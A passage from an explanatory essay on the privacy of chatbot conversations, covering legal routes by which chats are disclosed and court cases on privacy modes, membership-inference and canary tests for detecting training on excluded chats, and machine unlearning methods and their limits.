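The publishers also say OpenAI failed to disclose a collection of 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI answered that these were copies from the same body of logs as the 20 million. That may settle the matter for the lawsuit, but the copies still matter to users because OpenAI's deletion policy makes an exception for chats it has already separated from an account. A copy in such a collection might therefore survive after the user deletes the original. The motion also cites OpenAI's count of temporary chats, which would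 be the best available figure for how much people use the mode, but the count is redacted in the public version.

### Other ways a chat can get out

In the second part of the study of chatbot privacy, published in June 2026, Christakis identifies four ways a conversation can leave the user's control. A company may report it to the police, a government may demand it, an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain it, or a thief may steal it. The Times case is the largest example of an opponent in a lawsuit obtaining conversations. Christakis argues that the features that make assistants useful, such as memory and connected tools, also make the records more valuable to all of these parties.

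An off-the-record mode does little to prevent a report to the police. Providers keep these chats for a time, partly to detect misuse, and reviewers can report alarming ones. Christakis found that the public knows almost nothing about the companies' criteria for reporting, how many reports they make or how often those reports are wrong.

Governments can also ask a provider to preserve a user's records, which Christakis says quietly defeats both the delete button and temporary chat. Under US law, investigators can require a communications provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or other legal order. A temporary chat due to be deleted in a week could therefore be kept for six more months, and the user might not know.

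Most such requests concern a known suspect. Christakis also warns about "reverse-prompt" warrants, which would require a provider to identify everyone who had typed a certain prompt. Such a warrant might cover a temporary chat if the provider still had a searchable copy. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. People ask assistants about poisons and explosives for innocent reasons, such as writing novels, so a reverse-prompt warrant could expose many people who had done nothing wrong.

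Thieves can only steal data that a company has kept, but Christakis points out that laws requiring companies to announce breaches don't address how much sensitive data they keep.

### Is a chat with an assistant privileged?

Conversations with a lawyer have legal protections that conversations with an AI assistant generally lack. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the court considered whether either covers a defendant's chats with an AI tool.

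The FBI arrested the defendant, who faced charges including securities fraud, on 4 November 2025 and seized documents from his home. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, about 31 of the documents recorded exchanges in which he had asked a chatbot for reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected. He had later sent these documents to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that they were not privileged, a question the court described as one of first impression nationwide. The written decision also denied them work-product protection.

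Other courts have been more protective. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) cites two civil cases from the same year, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, in which judges refused to find that people had given up protection merely by using a public AI tool. The judges compared the tool to ordinary software. Trial courts in different districts don't bind one another, so this disagreement may last until appeals courts resolve it. Christakis distinguishes it from the already clear point that the provider's own records have no special "AI privilege".

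An incognito chat wouldn't have helped the defendant in *Heppner* if he had still saved the reports, because the FBI took them from his home and didn't need to ask the provider. These modes control what the company and the app keep, but they don't affect copies that the user pastes into a document or sends to somebody else.

### When users have a duty to keep chats

People involved in a lawsuit may also be legally required to keep their chats. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that the duty to preserve relevant evidence begins when someone reasonably expects litigation, which can be well before a complaint is filed. The firm warns companies about temporary sessions, which delete evidence by design. If evidence is lost because a party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, federal courts can order measures to repair the harm. If the loss was intentional, a judge can tell the jury to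 assume that the missing material was unfavourable to that party.

Suppose the payroll manager's employer dismisses them for missing meetings, and they plan to sue. Their earlier temporary chats about memory lapses were an ordinary use of the mode, assuming no dispute was expected at the time. Once they expect to sue, new chats about the lapses could be evidence, and using a mode that erases them could damage their case. The employer has the same duty to preserve evidence, including any chats in which managers discussed the dismissal with an assistant.

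The help pages for these modes could easily include one sentence warning users to keep chats that might matter in a legal dispute, which few people would think to do themselves. A detailed explanation of evidence law would be out of place there.

### When the privacy promise is on trial

Unlike the Times case, in which a court overrode a privacy promise, other cases have challenged the promise itself. The closest precedent is *Brown v. Google*, a class action that Chrome users filed in 2020. They complained that when they visited other companies' websites in Incognito mode, Google collected data about those visits through its analytics and advertising tools, which many sites use.

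Google argued that users had consented, because its privacy policy described the data collection and the Incognito screen warned that websites might see their activity. In August 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for Google without a trial, reasoning that Google had never explicitly told users that it collected this data while they browsed privately. The decision fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that many people expect private browsing to hide their searches from Google.

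The lawsuit also revealed that Google had data fields that estimated whether a visit came from an Incognito window. A magistrate judge sanctioned the company in 2022 for failing to disclose these fields in time. Users couldn't have discovered them from their own computers, because a researcher who recorded the browser's traffic could have seen data going to Google, but not how Google labelled it afterwards.

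Google settled the class action over Incognito mode in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to delete or strip identifying details from billions of records, to explain its data collection more clearly, and to block third-party cookies in Incognito by default for five years. The class received no money, though its members could still sue individually for damages. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether Google had broken the law. The settlement is still a warning to providers of AI assistants that a general notice in a privacy policy may not be enough when a mode's name suggests stronger privacy.

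In a 2023 case over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. They also alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it sometimes erased the audio but kept the written transcripts. ChatGPT users face the same problem when they delete a conversation but leave the saved memory behind, although the parents, unlike ChatGPT users, had no way to see the remaining copy.

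Amazon disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $25 million and change its practices. The case is good evidence that a large company's deletion process can miss an entire category of data, since Amazon would have had every reason to contest a claim it could easily disprove. It can't show how common such failures are, because regulators investigate only a few companies, usually after a complaint or a news report, and deletion that works properly doesn't lead to a court case.

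The settlement also barred Amazon from creating or improving its products with voice data that users had asked it to delete. A promise to delete data is weaker without that restriction, because a company can erase a recording after training its models on it.

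## Testing whether a model was trained on an excluded chat

If a company trained a model on chats it had promised to exclude, the user would see nothing unusual, but testing the model might provide evidence. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learns from, and a test called membership inference checks for that improvement on a particular text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where even a person's presence in the data is sensitive. Researchers have since adapted the test to language models, and *MRMMIA* (2026) applies it to an assistant's memory store instead of its training data.

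### Comparing losses

A language model gives a probability to every word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss on a text x adds up how improbable each actual word was:

ℓ(x) = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A word with a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the loss, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10. A low loss means the model predicted the text well.

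The simplest test flags a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold. It works badly because some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out that any decent model of English should give a lower loss to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The payroll manager's question about forgotten meetings might get a low loss just because many people ask such questions.

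So the tester needs to know what the loss would have been without that text in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate this by training many similar models, some with the text and some without it. They fit a bell curve to the losses in each group and ask which curve better explains the loss of the model under test:

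Λ = p(loss | text included) / p(loss | text left out)

Suppose the payroll manager's message has an average loss of 60 bits in models that weren't trained on it and 57 bits in models that were, with a standard deviation of 2 bits in both groups. If its loss in the model under test is 56 bits, Λ is about 6.5, which means a loss of 56 bits is about 6.5 times as likely if the model was trained on the message as if it wasn't.

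### Why false alarms matter most

Two rates describe how good such a test is. The true positive rate is the share of training texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both rates.

Suppose a fault sends 1,000 out of a million temporary chats into training. A test with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 500 of those 1,000 chats, along with 9,990 that were not used in training, so fewer than 5% of the flagged chats would have been trained on. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, only about 10 of the 510 flagged chats would be false positives.

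A test's average accuracy doesn't show how reliably it identifies training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues ran the simple loss test on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of training images and others. But when they allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 images, it identified no training images. Even among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the test rates as most likely to be training images, only 48% came from the training set.

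The same test was always right about the 1% of images with the highest losses, none of which had been in training. Such a test would be useful to someone who wants to know that a chat was not used in training, but it depends on the model learning nearly all its training examples well. An image classifier usually trains on the same images many times, while a language model may see a chat once among billions of other texts.

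### How well it works on language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on the Pythia models, which have public training data and up to 12 billion parameters. They scored each test by AUC, the chance that it rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

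Earlier studies had reported better results, partly because they took training texts from before a model's cutoff and comparison texts from after it, so a test could succeed by detecting newer topics. When Duan and colleagues made the same comparison with Wikipedia articles, the AUC of their best test rose from 0.579 to 0.796. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) similarly found that a test that scored close to 0.7 on texts from different dates scored about 0.5 on Wikipedia articles divided at random.

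These five tests used fairly little compute, so a stronger one might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 comparison models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the method with two bell curves, normally with 128 comparison models per test. For models trained with one pass through a realistic amount of data, the best AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553.

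The test was also unreliable on individual texts. Of the 1,000 texts it most confidently identified as part of one model's training data, 287 were not. Many verdicts could change with the random order of the training data. The test performed better when training repeated the same data. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

These results are good for privacy, since a model that is barely affected by training on a text is less likely to repeat it, but they also mean it is hard to detect when a provider has trained on a chat it promised to exclude. The models tested were much smaller than today's commercial assistants. Larger models were easier to test when the amount of training data stayed fixed, but not consistently so when the data grew with the model, so I wouldn't assume that commercial assistants are either easier or harder to test.

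### Fine-tuning leaves stronger traces

Providers first train an assistant on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, often conversations. A chat used in fine-tuning is much easier to detect than one used in the first stage, because each fine-tuning example has more influence and training may repeat it several times.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that compares a fine-tuned model with the original. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of the correct word even where the fine-tuned model still fails to predict it. The test looks only at those words and divides the total increase in their log-probabilities by the total decrease. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

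On a version of GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019) fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the new test caught 66.3% of training texts at a 1% false positive rate, while the best earlier method caught 17.5%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the new test caught 14.0%. In the imagined fault above, that would produce about 140 correct flags and 999 false ones.

The fine-tuning method greatly affects how many training texts a test can detect. The table shows the share detected at a 1% false positive rate, using news articles. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights.

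| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

An outsider who doesn't know which method a provider used therefore can't tell whether failing to detect a chat is evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. The main experiments also used only 10,000 training texts each. Fine-tuning on millions of chats would probably leave a weaker trace of each one.

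An auditor with many chats can combine the weak signals from each one. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) has separate tests for a single document, for a whole collection, and for identifying the suspicious part of a collection while limiting false findings. One of its case studies uses medical questions and answers, which are probably among the public data most similar to private chats.

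A rough calculation shows how much testing a collection of chats could help. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.553 means that training shifts the average score by about 0.19 standard deviations, which is too small to be useful for one chat. For the average of 400 independent chats, all either included or excluded, the shift is 0.19 × √400, or about 3.8 standard errors. A test with a 0.1% false positive rate would then detect the violation about three times in four, but only if the auditor knows what the scores would have been had the model not been trained on the chats.

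### The model that nobody can train

That condition is the basis of the most serious objection to membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider someone who wants to convince a judge. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag the text if the company had left it out:

FPR = Pr(test flags x | model trained on everything except x)

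To measure this directly, the accuser would have to retrain the company's model without x, preferably many times. An outsider doesn't have the company's data or methods, and even one run would cost far too much.

Testing the existing model on other texts doesn't reveal the false positive rate for x. Suppose that, because training is random, half of the models trained without x would still give it a suspiciously low loss, but none would do so for any of the comparison texts. The comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for x is 50%.

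Comparison texts also have to resemble x in every way that affects the loss. Newer texts cover different topics, and unpublished drafts are less polished. Even a perfect alternative version can mislead if the real one has influenced other writing. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because it would have learned the name from reviews and fan sites.

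A model could have a low loss on the temporary chat because it was trained on a near-copy from elsewhere. Although a private chat has less influence on the rest of the internet than a bestseller, the payroll manager may have typed the same question, in nearly the same words, into a search engine, a health forum and an ordinary chat.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that the tests they studied often flagged texts or other samples as training data when they merely resembled it. In court, a company could demonstrate this on its own model and argue that the accuser's data was only similar to its training data.

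### Planting a random secret

The main remedy Zhang, Das and colleagues propose is a canary, a random string that the tester plants before training. Because the tester picks the string at random from a known set, the test doesn't require training another model.

Suppose the payroll manager draws one of the 1,000,000 possible six-digit codes at random and types "My locker code is 482913" in a temporary chat. After the company releases a new model, a tester computes the model's loss on that sentence with each possible code and ranks the codes from lowest loss to highest. If no information about the draw reached the model, the ranking can't depend on which code the manager drew. Some codes will rank near the top because people like round numbers or birthdays, but the manager was no more likely to draw one of those than any other code.

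For any fixed model, at most k codes can be in the top k places. The chance that a random code is among them is therefore

FPR ≤ k / 1,000,000

If 482913 comes first, either the model learned from it or a one-in-a-million event happened. This holds for any model, so the proof doesn't need the missing comparison.

*The Secret Sharer* expresses the same ranking as exposure, where R is the set of possible secrets:

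exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

A code in first place has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. A code in 1,000th place has an exposure of about 10 bits, and a model that was not trained on it would rank it that high or higher one time in 1,000. An exposure of about 1 bit is typical by chance, because half of all codes have at least that much.

In one experiment, Carlini, Liu and colleagues inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into the training data of a small model. Of a billion possible numbers, the inserted one had the lowest loss, at 14.63 bits. The next lowest was 18.56 bits, for a number that differed by one digit, so the model made the inserted number about 15 times as probable as the second most likely one.

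The tester should leave a sealed copy of the code with someone else before training, to show that they didn't pick it after seeing the ranking. They must also keep the code out of every other chat and document, and test from an account that has never held it. Otherwise the assistant might get it from memory, which would be a different failure. If 1,000 people run the test and only the successful one goes public, the chance of a false accusation somewhere rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000.

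### Why a miss is weak evidence

If the code ranks first, the tester has excellent evidence that it went into training, but the tester learns very little if it ranks 600,000th, because models rarely memorize something they see once.

Training on a text can leave little evidence in a model. Carlini, Liu and colleagues describe Google's test of Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Researchers added random word sequences, called canaries, to a training set of more than a billion sequences, inserting each canary between 1 and 10,000 times. The rare canaries had negligible exposure. Even the one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, the level that an unseen canary would reach one time in 1,000. Models can memorize canaries much more readily from small datasets. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary that appeared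 four times.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a company trains on temporary chats, and that a canary would reveal this 2% of the time. After a miss, the probability should fall from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 9.8%

After a first-place result, the probability that the model was trained on the chat should rise above 99.9%, almost regardless of the tester's assumptions. After a miss, the probability depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

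Chats may be even harder to detect than these figures suggest. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, examines a common kind of fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict the assistant's replies but not the user's messages. If the payroll manager types a code and the assistant never repeats it, the model is not directly trained to predict the code.

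Getting the assistant to repeat the code hardly helps the test. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on about 10,000 bank customer queries, some of which contained four-digit codes that the reply had to include. When the codes were visible in the customer's message, their median exposure, a measure of memorization, stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy whatever code it saw. When they hid the codes from the message but kept them in the reply, exposure reached its maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances.

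So typing a secret and asking the assistant to repeat it, the most natural test, is particularly bad at detecting this kind of training. In the experiments on a model that reads screenshots, codes shown in scrambled form left a much stronger trace than codes shown plainly, with a median exposure of up to 8.76 after four appearances. A tester might therefore get better results by writing a code in a simple cipher and asking the assistant to decipher it. It is unclear whether this would work on a commercial assistant, and a single appearance might still leave no detectable trace.

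The result also depends on when a canary appears during training and which other canaries are in the data. With a constant learning rate, eight late appearances produced a median exposure of 13.29, compared with 3.68 for eight early ones. When the learning rate fell during training, early appearances produced higher exposure than late ones. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but 13.29 when the training data also included canaries that appeared more often. A provider could therefore run an honest audit with one set of canaries and miss a leak that another set would reveal.

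The best safeguard is a control, as in the recall test for memory. The tester plants other random codes in ordinary chats with training switched on. If many of those codes show up and none from the excluded chats do, this is real evidence that the exclusion worked, provided the company otherwise treats both kinds of chat alike.

### What an ordinary user is up against

The ranking needs loss values, which consumer chat apps don't display. Some developer interfaces, including OpenAI's and Google's, provide the word probabilities needed to calculate loss, but availability varies between models. The tester also has to know that the company trained the model behind the interface after the chat took place. To save effort, the tester could compare the code with 999 random alternatives instead of all million, but this would raise the chance of the code ranking first by coincidence to one in 1,000.

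Without loss values, a user can ask the assistant to complete "My locker code is". In 100 attempts, a model that wasn't trained on the chat would have at most a 100 in 1,000,000 chance of writing the code, or 1 in 10,000, so success would still be strong evidence. But this test is much less likely to succeed than one that uses loss values, since a code can rank first by loss without the model ever writing it. In the experiment with the number 281265017, the most probable first digit was 0, so always taking the most likely next digit would have missed the number. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the training texts that their test had correctly identified with the most confidence. They estimated that even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

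The company may also change the chat before training on it. A filter that removes personal details might well delete a locker code but leave the rest of the conversation. Random combinations of ordinary words would be less likely to be removed, and three words, each drawn from a list of 100, also give a million possibilities. But a paraphrase could remove those too. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single word or word fragment in training texts with a random one, their tests almost never flagged the altered texts. Swapping a few words for near-synonyms had a similar effect, although the meaning hardly changed. If a company trained on a close summary of the payroll manager's question, a test on the original wording might find nothing.

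### When the chat trains a different model

Companies can also use chats without teaching the assistant to reproduce them. For instance, they can use them to train a classifier that detects misuse, or a reward model, which scores the assistant's replies during training so that the assistant learns to write higher-scoring ones. Users can't query these models directly.

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, tested for this indirect use. The Google researchers simulated a provider that had promised not to use people's documents when training through a reward model. Ordinary text canaries detected violations barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54, so the researchers tried to plant a habit in the model instead. They put a rare marker in some documents, paired those documents with replies in an odd style, such as a particular string of emoji, and gave the replies good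 ratings. If the provider trained on the documents, the assistant should become slightly more likely to reply in that style when the marker appeared.

This test caught 67% of the violating models at a 10% false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.756. The reward model learned the habit well, but only about a fifth of the effect reached the assistant. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and the signal vanished below 0.1%. In a dataset of 144,000 conversations, the size of one the researchers cite, 1,440 planted conversations would have to survive the company's filtering to make up 1%. The experiments used small open models, and the test needed access to the model's word probabilities.

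With a false positive rate of 10%, one test is far too little evidence to accuse a company. The method also depends on ratings, which some providers treat as permission to train on a conversation. If a tester pressed thumbs-up 1,440 times and then detected training, the company could say the tester had allowed it.

A provider could run a much better test on itself by planting canaries in its own off-the-record chats and searching for them in the files it is about to train on. It could find a code that appears only once, before any model has learned from it, and could see in the files what a filter had changed. An outside auditor with access to the company's systems could do the same, but would need assurance that those were the files the company actually used. Cryptographic proofs about training data are meant to provide that assurance.

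## Removing a chat from a model that has already learned from it

Suppose an audit finds that a fault sent the payroll manager's temporary chat into training, and the company has already released the model. Deleting the chat from the company's files won't change the model's weights. The same problem arises when someone decides too late that an ordinary chat should have been off the record. Machine unlearning researchers want to repair such a model without training a new one. They have a clear definition of success, but the methods practical for large language models mostly don't meet it.

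### What counts as unlearning

Training involves chance, such as the order in which a model sees its texts, so a company that trains twice on the same data gets two different models. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare the whole range of models that a procedure could produce. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require that training on a record and then unlearning it give the same distribution of models as never using the record. If D is the training data and F the part to forget, exact unlearning means

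distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

Approximate unlearning lets the two distributions differ slightly. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a widely used version. Let U be the unlearned model and R a model retrained without F. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with U and R exchanged. In words, imagine any test that examines a model and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The chance of an alarm on the unlearned model can be at most e^ε times the chance on a retrained one, plus a small allowance δ. If the test raises an alarm on 1% of retrained models and δ is negligible, it can do so on at most 1.1% of unlearned models when ε is 0.1, and on at most 7.4% when ε is 2. When ε is 5, the limit is above 100%, so for this test it rules out nothing.

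Both definitions concern particular records. If the payroll manager also described the memory lapses on a public forum about health, a model that had perfectly unlearned the chat could still have learned about them from the forum.

### Retraining all or part of the model

The surest way to meet the exact definition is to remove the chat from the data and retrain the model from scratch. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that this is often prohibitively expensive for today's models. The law may also allow little time. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. A company could collect many requests and retrain once for all of them. If the model learned from the chat only during fine-tuning, the company could also go back to a copy saved before that stage.

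Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA, a training method designed to make later deletions easier. A company using it divides its data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Each record affects only one model, so deleting a record requires retraining only that model.

Suppose training time is proportional to the amount of data, and training on everything takes 1,000 hours. With ten equal shards, one deletion takes 100 hours. Slicing reduces this further. The company adds a shard's data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each addition. If the chat was in the seventh of ten slices, retraining can start from the copy saved before that slice was added. The later stages take longest because each one trains on all the slices so far. Slicing therefore saves only about 30% on average, which brings one deletion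 down to about 70 hours.

Sharding saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. Ten simultaneous requests for random records would affect about 6.5 of the ten shards on average (10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)). Thirty would affect about 9.6, which fits the researchers' finding that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards. One person's chats would also be spread across many shards if they were assigned at random, so a provider that expects deletion requests should keep each user's chats in a single shard.

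In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

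These experiments used classifiers. An assistant built this way would need ten models, each trained on a tenth of the data, to produce every reply. SISA also can't help with a model that a company has already trained in the usual way.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the exact guarantee also requires that people's deletion requests not depend on what the released models reveal. Requests to an assistant might depend on this, since a user who sees it repeat something private has a reason to ask for deletion. The paper restores a guarantee by choosing the data for each shard independently.

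### Training in reverse

Because retraining costs so much, most researchers who work on language models adjust the weights of the finished model instead. Ordinary training takes small steps that reduce the loss on a text x. Gradient ascent takes them in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(θ; x)

This makes x less probable, but the formula doesn't specify when to stop, and too many steps can ruin the model's ability to write. Researchers therefore usually train on texts the model should keep at the same time:

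minimize λ₁ · (loss on texts to keep) − λ₂ · (loss on texts to forget)

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts training that teaches a model to prefer some replies to others. It treats the text to forget as a reply to avoid, and changes the model less as that text becomes less likely to be produced. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, reports that NPO did better than gradient ascent at forgetting the target without harming the rest. Giving more weight to the texts to keep improved both forgetting and retention at first, but beyond a certain point the model forgot less of the target.

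Some methods change the model's internal activity instead of its word probabilities. One of these, RMU, pushes the activity that a forbidden text produces towards a random pattern. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know".

Unlearning can raise a model's loss on a message too far. In the earlier example, the payroll manager's message had an average loss of 57 bits in models trained on it and 60 bits in models that weren't. Good unlearning would bring the loss back to about 60 bits. Gradient ascent might raise it to 90, which would be extremely unusual for a model not trained on the message, so an outsider could tell that the company had tried to remove it.

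### Tests of forgetting

A fair test of unlearning compares the model with one that never saw the data. *TOFU* (Maini and Lipton, 2024) made this practical with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. No existing model could know these authors, so researchers can fine-tune one model on all of them and another on all except the ones to be forgotten. They then apply an unlearning method to the first model and compare how much probability each model gives to right and wrong answers. None of the methods tested in 2024 worked well.

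*MUSE* (2024) tests unlearning on news articles and books. Its six criteria include whether the model still repeats passages, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether membership inference can detect that it was trained on them. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts, with instructions to avoid any that could be answered from common knowledge. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that several methods made the model forget the target books but badly damaged what it was supposed to keep.

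Yoon and colleagues argue that many later studies stopped focusing on the comparison with a retrained model. Some used the invented authors but counted any failure to give the stored answer as success. RWKU, a benchmark about real people, has no retrained model to compare with, and WMDP measures whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge. Those may be sensible goals, but a low score doesn't show that the model resembles one that never saw the data. A model that never saw a biography may still guess part of it correctly, so a model that sometimes guesses right resembles it more closely than one that refuses every question about the person.

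The choice of score can also change which method looks best. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared eight methods on ten measures. Xu, Du and colleagues describe one of these methods, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on texts to keep. It strongly suppressed the target but did poorly on privacy because it moved the model too far from the retrained one. When privacy was left out of the overall score, the ranking reversed in this method's favour. A company removing a private chat would therefore choose badly if it relied on a ranking that ignored privacy.

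### Knowledge that comes back

Several experiments have recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

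*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that after unlearning, even training a model on unrelated data could restore almost all of its earlier performance. In some cases, rewording the question or giving the model five example questions and answers raised its accuracy more than tenfold.

Compression can have a similar effect. Companies often quantize models, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) gives an example in which a model's retention of the knowledge it was meant to forget rose to about 89% after quantization. Unlearning methods change the weights only slightly to avoid damaging the model, and rounding can undo these changes. For instance, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.409, both values round to 0.4 at one decimal place.

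These results are strong evidence that a model can stop revealing information without losing it, but they may not fully apply to a single chat. Deeb and Roger studied knowledge from the first stage of training, and their results suggest that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove permanently. A model trained on a chat only once may also retain too little of it for anyone to recover. In that case, a test that finds nothing after unlearning might also have found nothing before it.

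### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that research on "unlearning" has two different goals. Removal takes away the effect of particular training data, while suppression makes the model or the product around it less likely to show certain content. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

A suppressed fact can stay in the weights and come out in response to an unexpected question. A model retrained without someone's records could also reveal something about them. Suppose many other people with ages, jobs and symptoms similar to the payroll manager's consented to training. If a user then types in the manager's details, the model might correctly guess a health condition from what it learned about the others. Removal would have worked, since the model hadn't learned from the manager's records, but the manager might still feel exposed.

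Bogen and colleagues accept that suppressing information instead of deleting it is sometimes enough. In 2019, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results about people who requested it, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. But suppression can require a company to keep the information the user wanted deleted, because a filter must recognize a fact to block it.

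Yoon and colleagues agree with the distinction and would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removal. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) partly defends judging unlearning by a model's outputs. It objects to definitions based on retraining because auditors generally don't have the retrained model and so can't check them. It proposes a condition on the model's outputs that auditors can test statistically, and shows that this condition, together with a limit on lost usefulness, implies approximate unlearning. An output test can therefore support a claim of removal if it measures the right thing, but that requires much more than showing that the model refuses to answer.

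The right goal for removal depends on what the off-the-record mode promised. Suppressing the chat's contents in the model's outputs might keep a promise that the assistant won't bring the chat up, but it doesn't repair a breach of a promise not to train on the chat, because that promise is about how the company uses data.

### Why the finished model can't prove it

Examining a model's weights can't establish whether a company retrained it without a particular chat. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with and without a record can produce the same weights, within the small numerical errors that normally occur in training.

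Different batches of records can change a model in the same way because each training step averages the changes that the records in a small batch would make individually. In a model with a single weight, if the payroll manager's chat would raise the weight by 3 and another record would raise it by 5, a batch of the two raises it by 4. Two different records that would raise it by 2 and 6 have the same combined effect. A real model has far more weights, but Thudi and colleagues found batches with closely matching effects for standard models and datasets.

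A dishonest company could leave its model unchanged and produce a training log in which other records replace the chat. An auditor who repeated the logged steps would get the same weights as the unchanged model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable evidence a company can offer is that it followed a particular procedure. They suggest cryptographic methods for proving which computation took place.

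They present this as a refutation of approximate unlearning, but that claim is too strong for the (ε, δ) version. That definition compares all the models two procedures might produce, so one model that both could produce doesn't contradict it. But because both could produce the same model, nobody can confirm the guarantee by looking at a single released model.

An auditor who can run the procedure many times can do better. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) divide some data into batches and pick about half at random. They train a model with those batches, unlearn them, and try to tell from the resulting model which batches it was trained on. The further the auditor's accuracy rises above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, the larger ε must be.

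Methods backed by a mathematical proof passed the audit, which found only very small lower limits on ε. For methods without a proof, including gradient ascent, the audit often showed that ε was above 50. An ε that large provides no meaningful guarantee, since e⁵⁰ is about 5 followed by 21 zeros.

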